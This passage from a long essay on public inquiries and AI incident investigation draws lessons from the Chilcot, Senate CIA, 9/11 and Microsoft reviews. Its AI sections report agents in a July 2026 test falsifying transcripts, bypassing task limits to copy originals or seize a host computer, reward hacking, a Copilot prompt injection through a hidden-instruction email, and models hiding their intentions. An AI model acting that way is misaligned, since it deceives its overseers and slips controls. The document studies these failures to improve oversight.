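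The wait produced much better evidence. Chilcot published 29 of the notes with small cuts, including one from July 2002, eight months before the invasion, in which Blair told Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." Readers could judge how early Blair had committed himself. They saw only one side of the correspondence, though, because the inquiry had no access to American archives.

The argument also held up the next stage. British inquiries usually show people the draft passages that criticise them, along with the supporting evidence, and let them respond before publication. This is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who complained in court about a critical government report. Chilcot had hoped to begin it in October 2013, but he refused to send out criticisms until he knew which evidence he could publish, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Iraq Inquiry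 Debate* (2015). That delayed the start by about a year. The replies and final editing then took until July 2016. Chilcot wouldn't set a firm deadline for the replies, because some people had far more to answer than others.

Other inquiries have had similar delays. The Treasury Committee believed this stage took about 14 months in the regulators' report on the failed bank HBOS, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee Commissions Maxwellisation Review* (2016). But leaving it out also causes problems. David Elazar spent years protesting that the Agranat Commission had given him no proper chance to answer its accusations. Investigators may also miss a document that a reply would have included. A fixed deadline, with extensions only for people who have a lot to answer, would keep most of the benefit.

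MPs later asked Heywood whether Chilcot's delay had kept Britain from learning about post-war planning before it intervened in Libya in 2011. He said an earlier report would have been better, but that the government had learned other lessons along the way (UK Parliament). Neither the disclosure dispute nor the replies can explain that missed chance, since Chilcot finished his public hearings only a month before the intervention began. Only an interim report could have arrived in time, and Chilcot had rejected that idea, partly because he thought he couldn't judge the pre-war planning without examining what happened afterwards.

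### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2014) began investigating the destruction of the tapes in December 2007, and its staff read the CIA cables that described the interrogations. The CIA had told the 9/11 Commission that records like these would add nothing. The staff found that the interrogations had been much harsher than the CIA had told the committee, so in March 2009 the committee voted for a full study.

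The CIA would not send its files to the Senate, so committee staff read them at a secure office the agency set up in Virginia, on computers that it supplied and had promised not to search. Contractors read each document before the staff could see it. Over several years the CIA provided more than six million pages. However, the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said agency employees removed about 920 documents or pages in 2010 that the staff already had. The White House withheld about 9,400 more documents in case the President wanted to claim a legal privilege over them.

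Committee staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms, and took a printed copy of part of it back to the Senate. In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that the agency had searched the committee's side of the computer system to find out how the staff got the review. The CIA suspected the staff of breaching its security, while Feinstein thought the search might have violated the constitutional separation of powers. The CIA's inspector general concluded that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. Brennan apologised, but a review board he appointed later recommended no punishment.

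The committee still had enough evidence to conclude that harsh interrogation was not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had repeatedly misled others about it. The withheld documents may have left a bigger gap in public knowledge of the White House's role.

The staff did not interview CIA officers for the study, because a criminal investigation made witnesses unwilling or unable to talk, so they used transcripts of earlier interviews. Republicans on the committee and former CIA officials said this made the study unfair. The criticism has some merit, since officers could have explained why they believed the programme worked. But the cables recorded what officers reported at the time, before anyone had a reputation to defend. The committee approved the study in December 2012 but did not publish a summary until December 2014, after long arguments over redactions.

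### The evidence an AI investigation needs

Investigators of a serious failure would need training records and evidence about the people who ran the system, as well as the logs, system documentation and tool information that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The agent's instructions, what it read, its written reasoning and its actions, in order | Whether the written reasoning reflects how it really chose |
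| System documentation and change logs | How the developer built the system and what changed before the failure | Whether safeguards worked as described |
| Exact model version and settings | Which system failed, and whether it was behind other incidents | Why it failed |
| Tool information | What the agent could reach, and what state each tool was in before and after | Why the agent used that access |
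| Training data and rewards | Whether training rewarded similar behaviour | Whether the reward caused the failure, unless someone retrains the model without it |
| Ability to rerun the model | How often the behaviour recurs and what changes it | Exactly what happened the first time |
| Internal messages | Who knew about a problem, and when | What people said aloud or chose not to write down |
| Staff interviews | Why people made their decisions | Exact times and details, since people forget and protect themselves |

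In 2025, researchers discovered that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what could happen. *Incident Analysis* points out that outsiders still couldn't tell why the model followed the hidden instructions. It might have failed to distinguish them from the user's, or it might have recognised them as untrusted and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the email, the model's reasoning and its outputs to determine which happened, and the change logs to judge whether the fix was adequate.

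Investigators need more than a product's name to identify the version involved in a failure. In May 2025 someone changed the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who tested Grok a week later, when it had the same name but different instructions, might have found nothing wrong.

Training records are hard to interpret even for the company that made them. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, the company concluded only that several changes, each apparently beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination. But investigators still need the records to see how a company trained a model's reasoning before they decide how far to trust that reasoning. *Incident Analysis* cites research finding that penalising a model for writing about cheating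 could lead it to hide its intentions.

OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood team logs and conversations with staff, but not the research model or the training data. Companies that use other firms' models may hold even less. Insurers could become another source of evidence about those companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. But an insurer mainly needs to know who should pay, and it might keep the report private.

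### Evidence that disappears

Companies delete records automatically to save money and protect users' privacy. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. OpenAI did not tell Australia's government about the June 2026 breach of a benefits portal until 10 September, when a June log kept for 30 days would have been gone for more than a month.

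Someone therefore has to order a halt to deletion as soon as anyone suspects a serious incident. The order has to cover the logs and everything a rerun would need, including the software around the model. It should stay in force after the inquiry closes, until a court or regulator releases the evidence. The CIA destroyed its tapes within a year and a half of the 9/11 Commission closing. An order can't preserve what nobody recorded, such as calls on the FAA's unrecorded telephone lines, so investigators also depend on legal duties to keep data that apply before anything goes wrong.

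Broad orders to preserve records can compromise users' privacy. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this invaded users' privacy, and the duty to keep new conversations ended in September. An order after an AI incident could usually be narrower, covering particular models, accounts and dates, and could bar anyone from reading users' conversations until investigators showed that they needed them.

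Investigators also need to know what to ask for, which was the 9/11 Commission's problem with the tapes. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggests building a database of AI systems before incidents occur. If the database also listed the kinds of records each system produces, a company would find it much harder to claim that investigators hadn't asked for the right records.

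### Records that the system may have altered

Unlike a flight recorder, which can break but cannot falsify its record, an AI agent that can write to its own log may be able to change it. Agents in the July 2026 incident falsified small parts of their transcripts.

Companies can make later changes to a log detectable. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry and include it in the next one. If anyone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the entry after it. An agent that controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outside party. If the log still matches that hash later, this proves that nobody has changed the earlier entries since then, but not that they were true when the agent wrote them.

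To check an agent's transcript, investigators need records made by equipment the agent can't control. If the transcript shows no contact with an outside server but the cloud provider's network log shows a connection at that moment, the transcript is incomplete or false. Victims' logs are valuable for the same reason, and because the AI company can't edit them. The 9/11 Commission similarly corrected the FAA's chronology by going back to the original recordings.

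### Too much for people to read

The Senate's staff spent more than three years reviewing six million pages. A large AI failure could produce far more text in a few days, so investigators will have to use AI systems to sort it and then measure what those systems miss.

When software sorts documents for a trial, lawyers check a random sample of the ones it rejects, and investigators can do the same. Suppose a model sets aside 100,000 transcripts as irrelevant, and people read 300 of them at random and find nothing relevant. If 1% of the discarded transcripts were relevant, the chance of that result would be only about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300), so the investigators can be fairly confident that the true share is lower. But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 transcripts, and one of them could be decisive. People should therefore read everything from the critical hours, such as all the messages between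 the staff who decided to let a test continue.

A transcript may also contain text that looks like an instruction, and the model reading the transcript may follow it, as Copilot could with the malicious email. Investigators should run the reading model where it can't send messages or change files, and plant some transcripts with known contents to check whether it reports them correctly.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

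AI companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private, such as training methods that rivals could copy and details that would help criminals. Governments have tried several ways of letting inquiries use secret evidence, and each would need changes to work for AI.

Vetting investigators removes one reason for refusing them access, but the 9/11 commissioners' clearances weren't enough to get them the President's daily briefs. An AI inquiry would need a legal right to the evidence as well as trustworthy staff. Its experts might later work for a rival of the company they had investigated. A temporary ban on such jobs would reduce that risk but make it harder to recruit from an already small field.

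**Reading rooms.** *Incident Analysis* suggests letting investigators use sensitive models on the company's premises. This is sensible for a model at risk of theft, but the CIA's search shows the danger of working on the host's computers. Investigators should control their own machines and notes, and leave a sealed copy or a hash of every document with a court so that nobody can withdraw or replace one unnoticed.

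**Secret annexes.** The Senate committee published a summary of about 500 pages and kept the full study of more than 6,700 pages classified. An AI inquiry could similarly publish its conclusions and send the technical details of an attack to regulators and other developers. But recipients may ignore an annex. The Justice Department told a court in 2015 that it hadn't opened its copy of the Senate study. The inquiry could name the people who must read the annex and require each of them to reply.

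**An outside arbiter.** Heywood had worked in Downing Street from 1999 to 2003, so some MPs questioned whether he should decide which Iraq papers Chilcot could publish. Chilcot replied that Heywood had had almost nothing to do with Iraq, and that only he, as Cabinet Secretary, could see papers from governments of both parties. The United States has a panel of officials from several agencies that can overrule one agency's decision to keep a document secret. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* (2014) lists 9/11 Commission interviews that were released after an appeal to this panel, more than ten years after they took place. In an AI case, a judge with a technical adviser could require the company to explain how publishing each disputed passage would harm it or the public. The judge would also need a short deadline, because after ten years nobody would still be using the model.

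## Findings about culture

Investigators may find that dozens of capable people in an organisation made the same mistake, though nobody broke a rule. They may then make a culture finding, which means concluding that the organisation's habits, incentives or shared assumptions helped to cause the failure. Such findings are often right, but they are hard to act on. A president can't order analysts to question their beliefs by a set date, as he could order a new office to open, and Congress would find it hard to check whether they were doing it.

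Governments tend to respond to findings about an agency's habits with changes they can order. Israel created a unit to challenge its intelligence officers' conclusions after the 1973 war, the FBI reorganised after the September 11 attacks, and the United States wrote rules for analysts after the Iraq war.

### Groupthink and Iraq's weapons

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed "group think" for much of the error about Iraq's weapons. The psychologist Irving Janis had made the term famous in the 1970s, using it for the way small, close-knit groups suppress doubts to stay united. The committee used it more loosely, to mean a collective presumption that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported that CIA analysts treated ambiguous intercepts and satellite photographs as compelling evidence and discarded information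 that didn't fit.

The committee's most useful evidence is what people did in September 2002. The agencies normally took three to six months to write a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint judgement, but they wrote the one on Iraq in less than three weeks and didn't send it to a panel of outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. The agencies also didn't use their formal methods for challenging assumptions.

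Some people inside the government did hold different views. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq's small drones were meant to spread biological weapons, and the State Department's analysts doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Jervis objected to the word "groupthink" because the prevailing judgement came from many people in separate agencies, not from one small group. This affects the remedy, because a chairman who invites dissent may help a small group that is suppressing its doubts, but not a large number of people who have no doubts to express.

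The Silberman-Robb Commission accepted that analysts had good reason to start by assuming that Saddam was hiding weapons, since he had done so before. But it found that they gradually stopped treating this as an assumption. They looked for proof that Iraq had no weapons, when they should have looked for proof that it had them, and took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. They also didn't make clear to readers how much their conclusion depended on the assumption.

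The Senate committee noted that earlier panels had identified many of the same weaknesses. One panel, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, examined why the agencies had failed to foresee India's nuclear tests in 1998. Jeremiah urged the agencies to bring in outside experts to challenge their assumptions. Four years later, the agencies were in a hurry and did not consult outside experts.

### Turning the finding into rules

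This time Congress wrote the lesson into law, requiring standards for analysis in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The Director of National Intelligence set out those standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. Among other things, analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A central office grades the agencies' reports against these standards.

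Grading turns a vague aim, such as questioning assumptions, into something an official can check. But it works only if different graders would give the same report similar marks. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Better Together* and knew of no earlier systematic attempt. They recruited 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays, and trained them for two hours. Each person then graded the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly shortened version of the official scale.

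The researchers measured agreement as a number between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the reports rather than from differences between the graders.

| Graders whose marks are averaged | Reliability | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good |
| 6 | 0.768 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

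A single grader's mark is therefore a poor measure of a report's quality, but averaging several marks cancels out much of the individual error. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three graders. They found that one criterion, on the use of charts and other visual information, caused much of the disagreement. Without it, three graders reached 0.759, almost as good as six graders using the full scale. Professional graders might agree more than these volunteers did, but real intelligence problems are harder than invented ones.

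Graders can agree that a report is well argued even when its conclusion is wrong. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, criticise intelligence agencies for adopting methods because they sounded sensible, without testing whether they made judgements more accurate. Their main example is a technique devised by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. An analyst lists the evidence in rows and the competing explanations in columns, then marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. In 2010, when other specialists suggested testing the technique, Heuer asked whether they couldn't rely on common sense instead. In one later experiment, analysts who learned and used the technique made less logically consistent probability judgements than analysts who used their own methods.

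Mandel and Tetlock also worry that the training warns only against overconfidence. That was the error in 2002, but several studies have since found analysts to be underconfident. If they are, more warnings could make their reports vaguer without making them more accurate. Betts argues that each remedy brings a new kind of error, but an agency can measure this one by recording its forecasts and checking whether events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

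The standards in Directive 203 were still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American agencies had correctly predicted the invasion, but two weeks after it began, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told senators that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight. One success and one mistake can't show what the directive achieved. It has lasted, but there is little public evidence that it makes analysts more accurate.

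### Israel's devil's advocates

The Agranat Commission is best remembered for blaming officers and sparing ministers, but it also identified a fixed belief that Israelis came to call "the conception". The belief was that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. Military intelligence had a near monopoly on assessing the threat of war, so nobody with comparable standing could correct this view.

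In 1973, a junior Israeli officer's warning did not get past a superior. Israel later built up research staff outside military intelligence, and military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own conclusions. People often call the department *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that roughly means "the opposite is more likely". Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of the army's intelligence research, described it in 2007 as a group of respected, experienced officers whose papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers. This arrangement allowed dissenting views to reach them without first getting past a superior.

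Israel still had the department 50 years later, when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas was deterred and that it preferred economic relief to war. Israeli media later reported that the head of the department had circulated papers in the weeks before the attack questioning this view. The *New York Times* reported that an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched the attack plan Israel had obtained. A colonel replied that the scenario was imaginary.

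If these reports are right, senior Israeli officers heard the objections but didn't change their minds. The army's own investigation found that intelligence officers had misread Hamas's intentions for years and had dismissed the plan as unrealistic. An expert panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's investigations in November 2025 and listed the army's organisational culture among the causes.

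A devil's advocate may have little influence because disagreeing is the job. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups produced more and better solutions when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. The Israeli department also could not make anyone act. It could send a paper arguing that Hamas might attack, but an officer who disagreed could leave the border defences as they were.

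The department may have corrected other assessments that the public never heard about, so the attack doesn't prove that it was useless. The army could find out by counting how often the department's papers had changed an assessment or a deployment. It could also require officers who reject a paper to write down what evidence would change their minds. If an officer had written "a rehearsal of the plan" in July 2023, somebody would have had to explain why the exercise didn't count as one.

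### The FBI's two careers

Part of the FBI's problem before 2001 was that agents advanced by making arrests and building cases that would stand up in court. Intelligence work often means watching a suspect for longer or passing an uncertain report to another agency, and it may never produce an arrest, so ambitious agents had good reason to avoid it.

FBI Director Robert Mueller made preventing terrorism the top priority. The FBI put intelligence groups in all 56 of its field offices, created an intelligence directorate and roughly tripled its number of analysts. Congress could count these changes more easily than it could see how agents treated the new analysts. In 2005 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that some analysts were spending time on chores such as escorting visitors, answering telephones and taking out rubbish.

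Congress later asked for an outside review of how far the FBI had carried out the 9/11 Commission's proposals. The FBI's director appointed terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman, former attorney general Edwin Meese, and former 9/11 Commission member Timothy Roemer to lead it. Their March 2015 report found real progress in intelligence and information sharing, but judged that the FBI's intelligence work still lagged behind its law enforcement work. They wanted the FBI to treat analysts as a professional workforce with a status closer to that of agents.

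More than 13 years after the attacks, the FBI had completed its reorganisation but was still changing its culture. The new structure helped, because the FBI couldn't have raised the status of analysts it didn't employ. But a government that counted only offices and staff would have declared success around 2005. Few inquiries get the kind of follow-up review that revealed this gap. A later reviewer could repeat it by comparing how many analysts lead field offices or stay for ten years, and how often an analyst's report leads agents to open or drop a case.

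### Microsoft's security culture

In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Hackers had obtained a digital signing key that let them create passes to Exchange Online email accounts, and they read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

The board backed its conclusion with specific decisions:

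- Microsoft stopped changing its consumer signing keys by hand in 2021, after a change caused a large outage, and didn't build an automatic replacement. A key from 2016 therefore still worked in 2023.
- Its systems had no alarm for the use of such an old key. The State Department detected the theft, using detailed logs that it had paid extra for.
- In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for this, but took until March 2024 to correct the post.

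The board also compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies and found that they had controls Microsoft lacked. Jervis asks investigators to make this kind of comparison.

Microsoft accepted responsibility for the problems the report described. It had started a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and it greatly expanded the programme after the board's findings. Chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft tied part of senior executives' bonuses to security and made security part of every employee's performance review. It also moved its signing keys into better-protected hardware and automated their replacement, so the route the hackers used in 2023 would be much harder to use now.

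It is less clear whether people at the company make different choices. Within weeks of Nadella's message, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that regularly took screenshots of a user's activity. Security researchers showed that malicious software could easily read the stored images. Microsoft postponed the launch and redesigned the feature, but its own staff should have caught the problem. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after an incomplete repair left them a way in. One bad repair doesn't prove that the culture is unchanged, because any company that sells so much software will make mistakes.

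Microsoft publishes progress reports, but it chooses what to measure and assesses its own progress. The Cyber Safety Review Board was the natural body to check that progress, but it lost all its members nine months after publishing its own report.

### What makes a culture finding usable

The Microsoft finding led to quicker and more specific changes than the others, partly because it criticised choices that engineers could reverse. Managers had stopped replacing keys after an outage and never finished the alternative. A finding of groupthink is easier to accept and ignore, because each reader can assume it describes somebody else.

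Investigators also need to document the incentives behind a decision. Otherwise an organisation can replace the people who made the decision but leave their successors with the same incentives to repeat it. Finally, investigators need a measure that someone, preferably from outside the organisation, can repeat a few years later.

| Case | Decisions the inquiry identified | Incentives it documented | Measure someone can repeat |
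|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons | Rushed estimate, no outside review | Pressure of time | Grades under Directive 203, if several people do the grading |
| Israel, 1973 | Officers dismissed specific warnings | Few | None |
| FBI | Slow integration of analysts | Agents' careers depended on cases | Analysts' roles and promotion |
| Microsoft | Old key, missing alarm, late correction | Weak rewards for security work | Mostly figures the company chooses |

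Measures of safety culture can also mislead. If a company pays managers for good scores on a safety survey, employees will learn which answers their managers want. People are less able to fake their behavior when they don't know they are being tested. Companies already send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. An AI company could test its safety culture similarly, by planting a realistic alert and recording how staff respond.

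### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack contains much of the evidence for a finding about culture, but does not make one. It identifies two decisions that staff could have made differently: the advice on 27 June to let the test continue, and the return to testing on 7 July. OpenAI also says that it had long monitored its models' reasoning, but had concentrated on staff use of its best models for coding rather than on research tests. This habit meant that the models with the fewest safeguards got less of this monitoring.

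The report is unusually good on the models' incentives, but not on the staff's. In training, a model gets a reward for completing a task, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to change the time shown on a social media post. The website offered no way to do so, so the agent took control of the underlying computer and changed the time from there.

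OpenAI searched its records for this kind of probing and found that it became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Inquiries into intelligence agencies have never had such direct evidence of how a habit formed, and OpenAI can repeat the count for every new model. The company improved its search methods after the attack, so staff might not have noticed the trend at the time.

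There is no equivalent evidence about the people. The public doesn't know whether managers praised teams for finishing tests on schedule, or whether anyone had stopped a test over a false alarm and regretted it. Staff may also have become used to cheating by models. OpenAI describes such cheating as a common industry-wide problem and says it has fixed the vast majority of cases it has seen. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's seals so often before the Challenger disaster that they came to accept it. Interviews and internal messages could show whether something similar happened at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, which may bring out some of the messages.

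OpenAI's most promising change is that teams who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This moves the burden of proof onto those who want to continue. Silberman-Robb criticised analysts for misplacing that burden when they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons.

Even when a rule requires staff to pause, they may not do so if they know that a launch is due in a few days. An outside body could plant alerts without notice, some in quiet weeks and some just before a release, and record how often staff paused in time. If they paused in the quiet weeks but not before a release, the problem would be the culture rather than the rule. Other companies would benefit from the same test. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing, so the trust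 in test environments was probably not limited to OpenAI.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. Airwars' *USIR260228a* (2026), an entry in the monitoring group's record of civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182. Many people blamed AI because the US military had used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

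In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) disagreed. Former officials told him that people had probably put the site on a target list long before the war, as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Analysts then missed, or failed to record, the new walls and separate entrance that satellite images showed. He argued that AI would have been less likely to make this error, because even an internet search would have found the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treated the outdated data as the central failure, but used it to argue for accountability within the military.

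Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, distinguishes bad data from bad systems. He attributes Minab to bad data, because a person using the same database would have made the same mistake. He adds that an algorithm can quickly turn one wrong record into many wrong decisions, and he wants every investigation to examine both the data and the system. This rule is sensible but leaves out the people who had to decide whether to trust an old record.

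Later reports suggest that those people had chances to catch the error:

- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The targeting staff missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems didn't exchange information.
- CNN's sources said that the targeting software itself contained warnings to check old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
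- Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. They added that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) recounts.

These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). If the accounts are accurate, both sides of the argument are partly right. The data was wrong before any software processed it, but the software made it possible to attack more than 1,000 targets in a day, which gave people a strong reason to skip the check that might have found the error.

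To turn this into a usable finding, the Pentagon's investigators would need to identify who decided to bypass the warnings and who decided that the civilian-harm specialists would not review the list. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to reduce civilian harm, which the Trump administration ended in 2025, so some of the relevant decisions came long before the war. An official quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station, said that the failures went back years and involved several layers. That is probably true, but a report that spread the blame that widely could avoid naming any decision.

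The incentive may have been to produce more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Investigators could check this by looking at what commanders asked for each day and what they praised. To measure how well targets are checked, the military could record how long ago a person last verified each one. It could also hide known schools and hospitals in practice lists and count how many the reviewers remove.

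Investigators also need to know how often the same warning about old data appeared on other targets. Santoro calls the general lack of such figures the denominator problem. If nearly every target had the warning, staff had probably learned to click past it, and the military should redesign it and verify the target list before a war begins. If only a few did, someone chose to ignore a rare and specific warning, and that decision needs a much fuller explanation.

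## Why recommendations fade, and what keeps them alive

The Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm had its own staff and a published plan, but a new administration ended it after only about three years. A recommendation can fail long after an organisation has accepted it and carried it out. By then the inquiry that made it has usually closed, so somebody else has to notice the failure.

### How advice is lost

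Good advice gets lost in at least six ways:

- Accepted in principle only: a government endorses the aim but doesn't commit to any particular step. It can count the recommendation as accepted, as Australia did with some of the Robodebt proposals, and outsiders have nothing definite to check.
- No named owner: after a fire killed six people in a London tower block, Lakanal House, in 2009, a coroner asked the government to review its fire safety guidance. The department had left the subject largely to one official with little supervision, and it hadn't finished the review when Grenfell Tower burned in 2017, killing 72.
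- No money or staff: British officials drew 22 lessons from a 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic. By June 2020 they had completed work on eight, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.
- Public attention gone: in the decade without a major crisis that Zegart studied, the US government fully implemented about a tenth of the proposals for intelligence reform.
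- Inquiry dissolved: the 9/11 Commission closed in August 2004, four months before Congress passed the Act that created the new intelligence director.
- Change reversed later: one memo removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

Even modest losses at each stage of reform add up. Suppose each recommendation has an 80% chance of getting through each of the four stages of lasting reform (adopted, implemented, still operating, and effective when next tested). Of 100 recommendations, about 80 would pass the first stage, 64 the second, 51 the third and 41 the fourth.

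The next table, also invented, shows why it helps to know which stage is weakest.

| Case | Adopted | Implemented | Still operating | Effective | Share that survive all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 41% |
| Weak implementation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Weak implementation, but every proposal adopted | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Implementation improved | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |

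If recommendations fail mainly at implementation, persuading a government to accept all of them barely helps, while raising the chance of implementation from 20% to 40% doubles the number carried out.

The multiplication is too simple because recommendations don't all have the same chances. Suppose half of them have a powerful supporter and a 0.95 chance at each stage, and the other half have a 0.65 chance. The average is still 0.8, but about 50% survive, and roughly four in five of the survivors had a powerful supporter. An inquiry may therefore do better to find a determined minister or official to back a few important proposals than to publish a long list.

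### The Church Committee's permanent overseers

The Church Committee reported in 1976 that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters in the United States and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained millions of private telegrams. Congress had rarely asked the agencies what they were doing. The committee wanted permanent overseers as well as new rules, since the agencies could otherwise gradually return to these practices in secret.

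The Senate set up a standing intelligence committee within a month of the report, and the House created its own in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government, in most cases, to get a special court's approval before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Senators also drafted a more ambitious measure, a detailed legal charter for the agencies, but support faded after the Iranian hostage crisis and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1980 Congress settled for a short law on what the agencies had to tell the committees.

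The committees and the court still exist 50 years later, but presidents have evaded both. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform the committees, which learned of the sales from press reports that November. After the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court's approval. Officials briefed a few members of Congress, who couldn't discuss the programme with their staff. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the Vice President in 2003 that he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy at the committee's offices. The public learned about the programme from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

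The court has also approved requests it should have questioned. From 2006 it secretly authorised the NSA to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The court had approved all four because it depended on the FBI to describe the evidence fairly, and nobody argued the other side.

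Permanent overseers therefore didn't stop the agencies from returning to secret surveillance, but they made it easier to correct once it came out. In 1991 Congress required presidents to approve covert operations in writing. In 2015 it ended the bulk collection of phone records and made it easier for the court to hear from outside lawyers. The Senate's intelligence committee also carried out the study of CIA detention, which a temporary inquiry that closed in 1976 couldn't have done.

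Overseers can become too close to the people they oversee. The Senate originally limited members of its intelligence committee to eight years for this reason. It dropped the limit in 2004 on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, which thought members needed longer to learn the subject. A permanent AI body would also have to choose between limiting terms and letting members build expertise, with the added risk that its experts might hope to work for the companies later.

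### The 9/11 commissioners' report card

When their commission closed, the ten 9/11 commissioners raised private money and formed a nonprofit, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press for their recommendations. In December 2005 they graded the government's progress on 41 of the recommendations. They gave one A-minus, twelve Bs, nine Cs, twelve Ds, five Fs and two marks of "incomplete". The government got a B for the new intelligence director but a D for information sharing. One F was for failing to give the emergency services enough radio frequencies, and another was for distributing homeland security money with too little regard to risk.

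Anyone could understand the grades, and newspapers could print them in full. The commissioners also showed legislators how to raise some of them. For example, they noted that two of the Fs would improve if Congress passed provisions it was already considering.

The project closed at the end of that month. Democrats then campaigned on carrying out the remaining recommendations and won both chambers of Congress in November 2006. In August 2007 Bush signed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, which tied more of the grants to risk. It also required the government to publish its total spending on national intelligence each year, another subject the commissioners had graded F. The law that gave emergency services the extra frequencies and money for a national network did not pass until 2012.

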